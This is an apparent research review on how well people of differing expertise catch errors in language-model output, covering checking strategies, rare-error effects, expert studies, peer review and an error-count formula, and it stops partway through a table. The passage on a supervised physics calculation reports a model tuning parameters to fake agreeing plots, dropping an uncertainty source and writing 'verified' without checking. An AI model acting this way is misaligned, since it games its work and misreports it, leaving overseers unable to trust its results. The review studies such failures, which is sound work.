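Earlier experience with a tool changed how much people checked, even when that experience was very brief. A postdoc in data science had received inaccurate quotations from models before, so she looked up one of the quotations in a summary. She found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, concluded that it was correct and did not check the next two quotations. She had not checked the one before it either.

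A quotation that runs two sentences together without marking the gap is a misquotation by ordinary academic standards, so her check arguably gave her a reason to look at the others. She would have learned little even from a perfect match. If a model gets one quotation in five wrong, checking one quotation turns up no error 80% of the time, and checking four turns up none 41% of the time.

Students describe the same process over longer periods in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025). A computer science undergraduate came to trust ChatGPT more as he checked its answers and found them "accurate or close enough", though he still held back on important tasks. A postgraduate lost trust when he looked up references and found they did not exist. Both sensibly learned from evidence, but only from answers they could check. A model may do much better on questions a student can judge than on harder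 ones.

Discovering an error can make people cautious again, perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent, a model that edits a program directly. Two tasks contained no error, and two contained an obvious one, which made the automatic tests fail and came with a comment exposing the fault. The other two contained a hidden error that passed the tests. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors. They caught 12 of 24 when the hidden error came immediately after an obvious one, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

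The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between hidden errors that came before an obvious failure and those that came after one. The finding that caution fades quickly is therefore plausible but needs to be replicated. Their evidence on confidence is firmer. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

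Participants judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. Sixteen people caught one hidden error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught the error. Finding an error may itself make people feel thorough, which would explain some of that gap. Still, a researcher may learn more from asking how they checked an output than from asking how sure they are about it.

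### How the checks failed

Several of the methods that the 16 researchers used to check the model's output were faulty. The most tempting was to ask the model for its sources. A postdoc working in a new research area asked three times and got fabricated references in a neat academic format, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Two other participants asked for "reliable" or "verifiable" sources, but adding such a word does not make the model verify anything. A model with web search may well find a real paper, but it will look for one that fits a claim it has already made.

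Looking outside the model worked better for checking whether a reference existed. Participants searched for titles in Google Scholar, as did some of Nogueira and colleagues' interviewees, and this revealed the postdoc's fabricated references. The model's own links were less dependable. Two people followed links to pages that were missing or unrelated to the reference, which could mean that the source was invented or only that the link was wrong.

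Participants usually checked a claim by opening the paper and searching for the model's words. The data scientist searched for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then dropped the word "theory" and found the passage. Others gave up because the model had reworded the paper or they couldn't remember the exact phrase. A word search can therefore miss a claim that is in the paper, and it can also find a matching sentence that doesn't support the claim, such as one describing a view that the authors go on to reject.

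Errors also led people to reject good sources. The postdoc interested in storytelling opened a paper that Consensus, a search tool for research papers, had wrongly labelled a systematic review, and discarded it because he had no use for systematic reviews. He believed the label on the website but distrusted the chatbot version of the tool, which had called the paper a "study". A mistake like this leaves nothing to check in the finished review, because its only effect is a missing paper.

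Some participants consulted a second model. A law student was somewhat reassured when ChatGPT and Gemini gave the same answers, although two models can make the same mistake. A finance student who had asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula didn't trust its arithmetic, so he ran the numbers himself in a programming environment, which is a stronger test than comparing models.

His was one of the few checks aimed at reasoning. Nearly all the others were checks of sources, which could not expose a logical error. The psychology student came close to checking the reasoning when they asked Copilot why it had called their example a "deductive inference". The reply did not make this clearer, so they turned to a paper they already knew. Someone without such a paper, or without the training to follow it, would have had to accept the model's answer.

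A model can also introduce errors after a researcher has checked the text. The researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed reported that when a model polished their text, citations sometimes moved to a different claim and the meaning shifted slightly. Even a sentence that its author carefully checked against the source may no longer match it after the rewrite, though it will probably read better. Researchers who check only before the last round of editing will miss any errors it introduces.

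### When errors become rare

Psychologists have long known that people miss things more often when those things are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect and study it mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more when targets appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so training does not remove it.

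One explanation is that people who rarely find anything become less willing to say they have found something. Another is inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the low-prevalence effect occurs when people check a language model's output, by varying the share of wrong statements and measuring how many readers miss. The nearest evidence comes from people who label medical images used to train AI systems. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, kept the share of abnormal blood cells at 20% but varied how often they appeared among the practice images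 on which labellers received feedback. Labellers missed fewer abnormal cells when the practice images had a balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells. This suggests that people's expectations matter as well as the true rate, but the labellers were looking at cells, so the result may not apply to reading arguments.

The effect may well carry over to checking text, because it has appeared in tasks as different as finding letters, reading mammograms and spotting hazards on the road. But a newcomer can look straight at a wrong claim and notice nothing unusual, which is less likely to happen to someone searching for a weapon. Newcomers would therefore miss many errors even if errors were common, so rarity might cause fewer extra misses than in those tasks.

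Deutsch and Oca's engineering students caught 92% of wrong solutions and wrongly flagged 21% of correct ones when half the solutions were wrong. Their results give a rough idea of how large the effect of rare errors could be. If a fall in the error rate to 1% shifted their threshold for flagging as much as it seems to have shifted that of Wolfe's searchers, and left their ability to detect errors unchanged, they would catch about 68% of errors and wrongly flag about 4% of correct claims. In a review of 1,000 claims with 10 errors, they would miss about three errors instead of one, but raise about 40 false alarms instead of 208. If they missed errors through inattention instead, they would not necessarily save as much work.

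Better models would then be harder to check, though the checked text would still contain fewer errors. If 500 of 1,000 claims were wrong, the students would miss about 40. Cutting the model's errors fiftyfold, to 10, would reduce the missed errors about twelvefold. But if the students stopped checking because the model was so rarely wrong, all 10 errors would stay in the review.

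## How much does expertise improve error detection?

Subject experts catch more of a model's errors than newcomers do and raise far fewer false alarms. In the most detailed measurements, specialists caught 82% to 98% of the errors in material close to their own work. But clinicians caught only 44% of the errors on medical questions they found hard themselves, and journal reviewers found about a third of the major errors that experimenters planted in manuscripts.

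Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, such as which drugs interact, experience in designing studies and writing and reviewing papers, or familiarity with language models and the ways they fail. A chemistry professor who needs a method from epidemiology has a lot of research experience but little of the relevant knowledge, and one of their students may know far more about chatbots. Most studies compare people who differ in more than one of these ways. The evidence that subject knowledge helps people find errors is fairly strong, while the evidence for the other two is weak or contradictory.

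### Differences among learners

Even a beginner's limited knowledge makes some difference. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups, and all of them worked on twelve problems. One group received feedback from a language model that was always right, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received only wrong feedback, and the fourth received none. Learners answered the same questions before and after, and the first score measured what they already knew.

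Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those who scored higher at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback. Prior knowledge did not significantly change how the feedback affected anything else the team measured, such as confusion or learning. A low rating is weaker evidence of error detection than identifying a specific error, because a learner can sense that feedback is unreliable without knowing which step is wrong.

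In their abstract, Steinbach and colleagues report that the group given only wrong feedback found it more useful than the groups whose feedback was right all or half of the time, but also that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. These statements contradict each other, so the study is a poor basis for claiming that learners like wrong feedback.

Learners who received only wrong feedback improved more than those who received none, though they were more confused and took longer. Steinbach and her colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result. Li's statistics learners, by contrast, scored far lower on problems where the chatbot had made an error. One possible reason for the difference is that learners soon notice when feedback is always wrong but are less likely to notice an occasional error among correct replies. The group whose feedback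 was wrong half the time showed no significant learning gain, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

### Specialists and capable outsiders

The gap is much wider between specialists and skilled people from other fields. In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. It reports 34% for highly skilled people from other fields, although they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

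Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers, even after half an hour of searching, and the specialists knew between 53% and 65%.

GPQA measures how often people can answer a hard question, which is only indirect evidence of how well they can check an answer. Checking is sometimes much easier. For example, people who can't solve an equation can still test a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. Checking can also be harder, because a model's explanation may persuade someone to accept a wrong answer when they would otherwise have stayed undecided.

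We can roughly estimate how well people would check a model's answers from how well they answer the questions themselves. Suppose they work out their own answer and reject the model's whenever it differs, and their mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options. The outsiders, who answer 34% of questions correctly, would then reject 78% of the model's wrong answers, but also 66% of its right ones. Specialists who answer 74% correctly would reject 91% of the wrong answers and 26% of the right ones. The outsiders' sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.4, close to that of the adults tested by Steyvers and colleagues, and the specialists' would be about 2.0, close to that of Deutsch and Oca's engineering students.

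The calculation probably overstates how well both groups detect errors, since the model may well give the same wrong answers that people tend to choose. The gap between the groups is also wider than it would be for ordinary research claims, because the question writers tried to write questions that outsiders couldn't answer even with a search engine. In a literature review, by contrast, a newcomer can check many of the claims by opening the cited paper.

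### The same wrong advice at different levels of training

The most direct test is to give the same wrong output to people with different levels of expertise. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test. An image-recognition system diagnosed photographs of skin, and for some participants a language model, GPT-4V, explained the diagnosis. The participants included 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from harmless moles. Each of them saw 12 photographs, and the system was wrong about two.

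A wrong diagnosis lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with the language model's explanation. A correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 points with one. The explanations therefore made people follow the system more whether or not it was right. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes a similar problem with written advice. Participants without medical training could find answers persuasive and satisfactory even when physicians judged them inaccurate.

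Xu's team also tested 153 primary care physicians and concluded that wrong advice did not reduce their accuracy, even when it came with an explanation. This is weak evidence that the physicians recognised the errors, because their accuracy had little room to fall. Their task was much harder than the public's because they had to name the condition themselves, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. If the cases with wrong advice were about as hard as the rest, a physician who copied every wrong diagnosis could lose only about 11 or 12 percentage points of accuracy. Members of the public were right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could fall much further.

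The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task as the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a release from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than experienced physicians did. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." His explanation is that an expert can test a model's reasoning against what they already know, while someone less experienced may treat the reasoning as part of the evidence.

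An experiment with radiologists gives clearer numbers, although it did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

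| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. An evaluation that contains only correct advice would therefore show hardly any benefit from expertise. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the study divided 27 people among three groups, and real products may make fewer errors than the simulated one in this study.

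### Specialists checking a model's arguments

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured how well specialists judge longer model-written answers and programs. They needed material with known faults for testing AI systems, so they paid experts to check the material and then estimated how closely another expert would match the agreed verdicts. The material included legal and surgical arguments, computer programs, and arguments about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Their published rates can also be used to estimate sensitivity.

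| What the experts checked | Flawed items caught | Correct items wrongly flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 98% | 1% | 4.4 |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 87% | 1% | 3.4 |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 9% | 2.6 |
| Answers to difficult medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |

If the programmers thought a program was wrong, they had to supply an input on which it failed. This gave them an unambiguous test, which is rare in other fields. The figures for surgery come from a majority vote of three clinicians, so a single clinician might do worse. For law, surgery and Lojban, Recchia's team also left out sentences on which the original reviewers had disagreed. These made up about a fifth of the sentences on surgery and were presumably among the hardest to judge.

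In a hypothetical literature review of 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, a checker who matched the legal expert's rates would catch about 41 errors and wrongly flag about 34 correct claims, so more than half of the flags would be right. A checker who distinguished correct from incorrect claims as well as the adults tested by Steyvers and colleagues, and rejected claims as readily as the engineering students, would catch about 34 errors and wrongly flag about 520 correct claims. The first checker would catch only seven more errors but would have 75 flagged claims to look up instead of 554. At five minutes per claim, that would take about six hours instead of 46. The groups judged quite different material, so these figures only illustrate how large the advantage of expertise could be.

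The low figure for medical exam questions comes from clinicians who were, in effect, working outside their expertise. Recchia and colleagues selected the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and excluded any whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search. The clinicians could use the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but each agreed with the exam's answer key only 51% to 59% of the time.

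Some of the disagreement may not be due to mistakes, because most of the clinicians worked in Britain and the exam follows American practice. The team tried to allow for this by dropping 97 questions on which neither clinician agreed with the key, and calculated the 44% from the remaining 222. A medical degree seems to have helped these checkers, since their sensitivity was well above that of laypeople in other studies. But a checker who performed at the rates in the table would still miss 28 of the 50 errors in the literature review.

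Experts found it even harder to say exactly what was wrong. A second clinician's account of the problem matched the main reviewer's for only 34% of the flawed medical answers. The rate was 59% for the legal sentences, and just 26% when programmers read arguments that reached the correct verdict about a program by faulty reasoning. Part of the mismatch may come from experts choosing different faults to mention. But Recchia and colleagues examined common failures by hand and found that the programmers often missed subtle errors in these arguments. Even a specialist has less reason to check the steps of an argument when its conclusion is true.

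### Research experience and journal review

Journal reviewers usually have both subject knowledge and research experience, and their task is to find faults. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomised trials. They invited 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*). Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each report, and they found on average 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33% (*Keep calm and carry on*).

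That is lower than the 54% that Fan and Chang's undergraduates achieved, but students aren't necessarily better checkers. The students had to mark every error, whereas a journal reviewer who sees two fatal faults already has grounds to recommend rejection and may not list the rest. People also wrote the manuscripts, so the experiment shows how much experienced readers leave unreported in a research paper, but doesn't test whether a model's fluent style makes that worse.

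Reviewers also miss many omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A missing detail about how researchers assigned patients to treatments can change how much a reader should trust a result.

Training has not reliably improved reviewing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers. The training included workshops, self-study packages, feedback from editors and discussions with a senior reviewer. Overall, it had no effect on report quality, though the trials' results were inconsistent and the combined estimate was imprecise. Ratings of report quality are also a crude measure of how many errors a reviewer found.

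The courses may have been too short. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* notes that brief courses produced only temporary improvement or none, and suggests that longer, more structured programmes might do better. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* is less hopeful about teaching established researchers, and suggests that people may need to learn to review before journals ask them to. It also cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice alone makes people better at finding errors.

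Seniority and past training also do little to identify good reviewers. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 reviewers for one specialty journal and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, they found no identifiable type of formal training or experience that predicted how well someone reviewed.

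Everyone in that study was already an experienced reviewer, so it can't show that a first-year student would have done as well. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites other data that link a background in statistics or epidemiology to higher ratings. That seems to conflict with Callaham and Tercier, who found that formal training in statistics made no difference. Perhaps taking a course matters less than using statistics every day. In any case, a research group can't assume that its most senior member is its best checker.

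### Familiarity with language models

Doctors who learn how models fail might be better at resisting wrong advice. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

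*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received language model recommendations with no planted errors with physicians who received recommendations with errors in half of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of about 18 points.

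Only three of the six cases had wrong advice, so the average over all six doesn't show how much harm each error did. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop in them was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the preferred diagnosis. The drop would be smaller if the errors also disrupted work on the other cases, for example by taking up time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone looked at the advice.

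Every physician in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It does show that even with a medical degree and 20 hours of instruction, physicians could still make serious errors in cases that most of their colleagues who received correct advice diagnosed correctly.

Recchia's medical reviewers provide a small test of whether a specific warning helps. For the last 170 of the 319 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had answered only 20% of them correctly. After the warning, the one clinician who answered every question agreed with the model less often (from 69% to 58% of the time) and with the answer key more often (from 46% to 58%). The other clinicians, who shared the questions among themselves, agreed with the model on 54% of questions both before and after the warning. Knowing a model's error rate does not tell a checker which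 answers are wrong. The questions also changed when the warning began, so the first clinician's improvement may have another cause.

Everyday chatbot use is not consistently related to error detection. Among Li's learners, heavier users reported more errors, but among Deutsch and Oca's students, they gave fewer correct verdicts.

### Where specialists lose their advantage

Extra experience does not always help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations from an image-recognition system improved dermatologists' diagnoses, but the improvement was unrelated to their self-reported experience (a correlation of −0.08 among 61 people). This result is about how much explanations helped, not how well dermatologists detected errors, so it doesn't contradict the radiology experiment.

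A more serious failure occurs when a wrong answer comes with a source that seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer of a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own.

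The system raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the system was wrong show how well specialists resist an error they can recognise. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them (65%).

Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that none of the passages supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. So in almost half of these 48 decisions, specialists who had already found the right answer misjudged a passage. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

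The percentages are imprecise because they are based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. Some physicians may have doubted their own answer before they read the passage, and then read it more generously. Either way, opening the source, which is the standard remedy for an unsupported claim, did not protect them from error.

These physicians had at least chosen an answer before they saw the model's. Xu and colleagues tried both orders, and according to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred more when they saw the system's suggestion before making their own judgment, especially if a language model had written an explanation. A researcher who asks a chatbot about a paper before reading it is in the same position, however well they know the field.

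## What happens when no expert is available to check?

Many inexperienced researchers have no expert to ask. To measure how much this matters, an experiment would have to give beginners the same model outputs, provide an expert checker to only some of them, and count the remaining errors. The experiments described so far mostly tested people working alone and compared those who knew more with those who knew less. The closest evidence on expert checking comes from cases in which specialists examined research that a model had done with limited help. No beginners took part, so these cases show which errors a beginner would have had to catch, but not how many they would have caught.

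### A supervised physics calculation

In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. He gave it only written instructions and never edited its files. He picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published his account on its website, and nobody else has counted the errors. However, much of the account is unflattering to the model.

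When electrons and positrons collide, other particles spray out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray. At one point in the distribution of this number, the usual approximations produce nonsense, and Claude's task was to correct the prediction there.

After three days, Claude had completed 65 of the tasks in its plan and written a 20-page draft. The draft looked professional, and its plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. Later he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources. Claude left one out because its effect seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the finished paper looks much like the faked one, so nobody could have told which to trust by looking at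 them.

The most serious error was in the formula that all the later results followed from. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. He then told Claude in two sentences what to rederive, and Claude got it right.

When Schwartz had Claude compare the draft with its own notes, it often found formulas that didn't match. But this comparison can't expose an error that is in both the notes and the draft. After a few days of corrections, Claude found no more mistakes when he asked it to look, although the central formula was still wrong. Schwartz observed that it tended to stop after finding one error and to write "verified" when it had checked nothing. He once asked it to verify that its formulas agreed with a simpler approximation, and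 it produced documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper.

Schwartz knew his field well enough to know what to ask. He knew which uncertainties belonged in the band, questioned a term that seemed off, and knew the standard tests, such as whether a result reduces to the known answer in a simpler case. Once he had named a test, Claude could carry it out in about five minutes, and each one exposed mistakes. A beginner could have typed the same instructions but would not have known which ones to give. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations, and still found a few places where all three models had missed terms.

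The project took two weeks, including all the checking. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. A beginner with the same draft might have stopped on the third day.

### Thirty specialists and 39 proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Its first trial, in February 2026, had ten problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models the organisers tried themselves produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of these already existed. Because the models were confident in all ten proofs, their confidence could not help a reader identify the eight wrong ones.

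OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems. On 14 February, its chief scientist said he and his colleagues believed six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Outside mathematicians soon pointed to a possible hole in at least one of the six. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI put the number at "at least five", with several others still under review. It had first thought its proof of the second problem was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians led it to believe the proof was wrong. Although OpenAI employs researchers who know some of these fields well and had received expert feedback on some of the proofs, it still needed people outside the company to correct its view of one of them.

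The second round, in June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three systems that university teams had built on top of commercial models. One system failed to answer one problem, which left 39 solutions. The organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. At least two of the three graded each solution to their problem, without knowing which system had produced it.

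On the specialists' advice, the organisers passed 17 solutions as correct or needing only small repairs, judged three to need major revisions, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, and one passing solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. The specialists therefore identified good work as well as errors, whereas a beginner might have thrown away the good work along with the bad.

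Some faults needed little expertise to find. Several of the rejected solutions included statements that they were incomplete. Another relied on a theorem cited to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper doesn't contain the theorem, and a careful student could probably have found this out by opening it.

Other faults were much harder to see. One solution to a problem about equations with random noise was presented as a complete proof, but its key step cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows for exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Opening the cited source would help only a reader who noticed the missing "almost" and understood why it mattered.

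The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained the routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A beginner who spot-checks the steps they can follow will therefore tend to check the routine ones and miss errors in the hard ones.

A correct proof can also fail to credit its source. Two of the passing solutions to one problem reused the argument of a recent paper, and even its labels, without citing it. Checking each step would not reveal this, so only someone who knew the earlier paper could notice the missing citation. A student who submitted such a proof could be accused of plagiarism.

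The specialists sometimes found the grading difficult. In one case they debated whether a solution deserved rejection or major revisions, and spent a long time discussing whether one of its claims, wrongly presented as established, might still be true. Because nobody had planted errors, we can't tell from the grades how many the specialists missed.

### Studies with sound numbers and bad conclusions

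Empirical studies can fail in ways that are harder to define than a gap in a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, a system that plans and runs its own experiments. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate computing time. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

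The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in its data. When these failed, it concluded that no internal signal would work. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other reviewer found the choice of experiments bizarre and suspected that the agent had chosen which results to present after seeing them.

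Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data the way Claude had in Schwartz's project. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted those claims, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. A beginner could therefore have rerun the code, gotten the same numbers and still had an unsound paper.

Automated reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' objections, but had listed them among a lot of minor ones. The experts knew which objections were fatal. They may have been harsher than other reviewers, because they knew that a machine had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues considered the papers unambiguously poor, and they released the reviews so that others could judge.

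### Can peer review take the expert's place?

It would be risky for a researcher with no expert nearby to rely on a journal's reviewers to find errors, even if every reviewer were a specialist. The *BMJ*'s reviewers reported only about a third of the major errors planted in manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference reviewers often lack the right expertise and do not have to verify every line. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

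A paper built on a language model's idea can be disputed after publication, as happened to one by the physicist Stephen Hsu. In late 2025, Hsu announced in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that *Physics Letters B* had published the paper, and that its main idea came from GPT-5. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state, a property called linearity. Some physicists have proposed nonlinear theories, in which the rule does depend on the state. In the paper, Hsu examines which of these theories conflict with relativity. GPT-5 had proposed a mathematical test for deciding this.

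Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first wrote in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics, but objected that physicists had answered the question 35 years earlier. After a closer look, he added that the test also targeted the wrong property. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) argues that the test detects whether a theory is local, meaning that its rule of change combines only quantities at the same point in space.

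| Theory | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

The two columns are identical, so the test does not detect nonlinearity at all. The local nonlinear theory passes, although earlier work had shown that it would allow faster-than-light signals. In the paper, Hsu recognises that the test alone does not rule this theory out and offers a further argument, which Oppenheim considers unwarranted.

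Another physicist, Kajuri, is less critical in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He accepts that the test picks up nonlocality but thinks it could still be useful, because it excludes a recent nonlinear model that nobody had clearly ruled out. He also raises a new objection, that a 1994 result casts doubt on the whole framework GPT-5 chose.

Hsu replied to Oppenheim that the recent model's creators believe it escapes the older objections, and that the new conditions may rule the model out because they are more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He replied to Kajuri that the 1994 result concerns how a system evolves between distant moments, not the small local changes that his own conditions cover. Specialists therefore disagree about how much of the paper is correct, so it would be wrong to count it simply as an error that the reviewers missed.

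Still, if Oppenheim is right, Hsu missed the error despite being an experienced physicist, and so did the second model he used to check the first, the journal's reviewers, and Oppenheim on his first reading. Hsu has warned that even experts can miss a model's mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. A beginner who relied on the journal would have had fewer safeguards than Hsu did.

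A result can be right even if no expert was available to check it. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* describes Brandon Yates, a self-taught amateur who published a paper on general relativity in June 2026. Yates, who is still looking for a mentor, said he had used AI for wording, for formatting and for help with a script that verified the mathematics. The reviewers asked only for changes to the presentation. Another physicist complained to the journal about his lack of training and suspected heavy use of AI, but Retraction Watch does not report any specific error identified in the complaint. The specialist whose lectures had inspired Yates found the paper unoriginal but saw nothing objectionable in it. Software could check Yates's result exactly, which is not true for many researchers.

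### How many errors remain?

An expert often checks only part of the work. A supervisor may read one chapter of a thesis, or only the methods section. A simple formula shows how this affects the errors that remain after all the checks.

Suppose a model's output contains E errors and a beginner catches a share n of them, leaving E(1 − n). An expert then reads a share s of the output and catches a share x of the errors in it. If the errors are spread evenly and the two checks are independent, the expert catches a share sx of what the beginner left, and the expected number of residual errors is

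E(1 − n)(1 − sx).

In a hypothetical example, a language model's output contains 40 errors, of which a beginner catches 30% and an expert catches 70%. The beginner alone leaves 28 errors. If the expert then reads a quarter of the output, about 23 remain, since 28 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.7) = 23.1. If the expert reads everything, about 8 remain.

Independence here means that the expert is just as likely to catch an error the beginner missed as one the beginner caught. That is probably too optimistic, because some errors are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone to spot. At the opposite extreme, the expert would catch every error that the beginner catches, plus some others. An expert who read everything would then find 28 of the 40 errors, including the beginner's 12, so the beginner's check would add nothing and 12 errors would remain.

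| Share of the output the expert reads | Errors left if the checks are independent | Errors left if the expert catches everything the beginner does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 |
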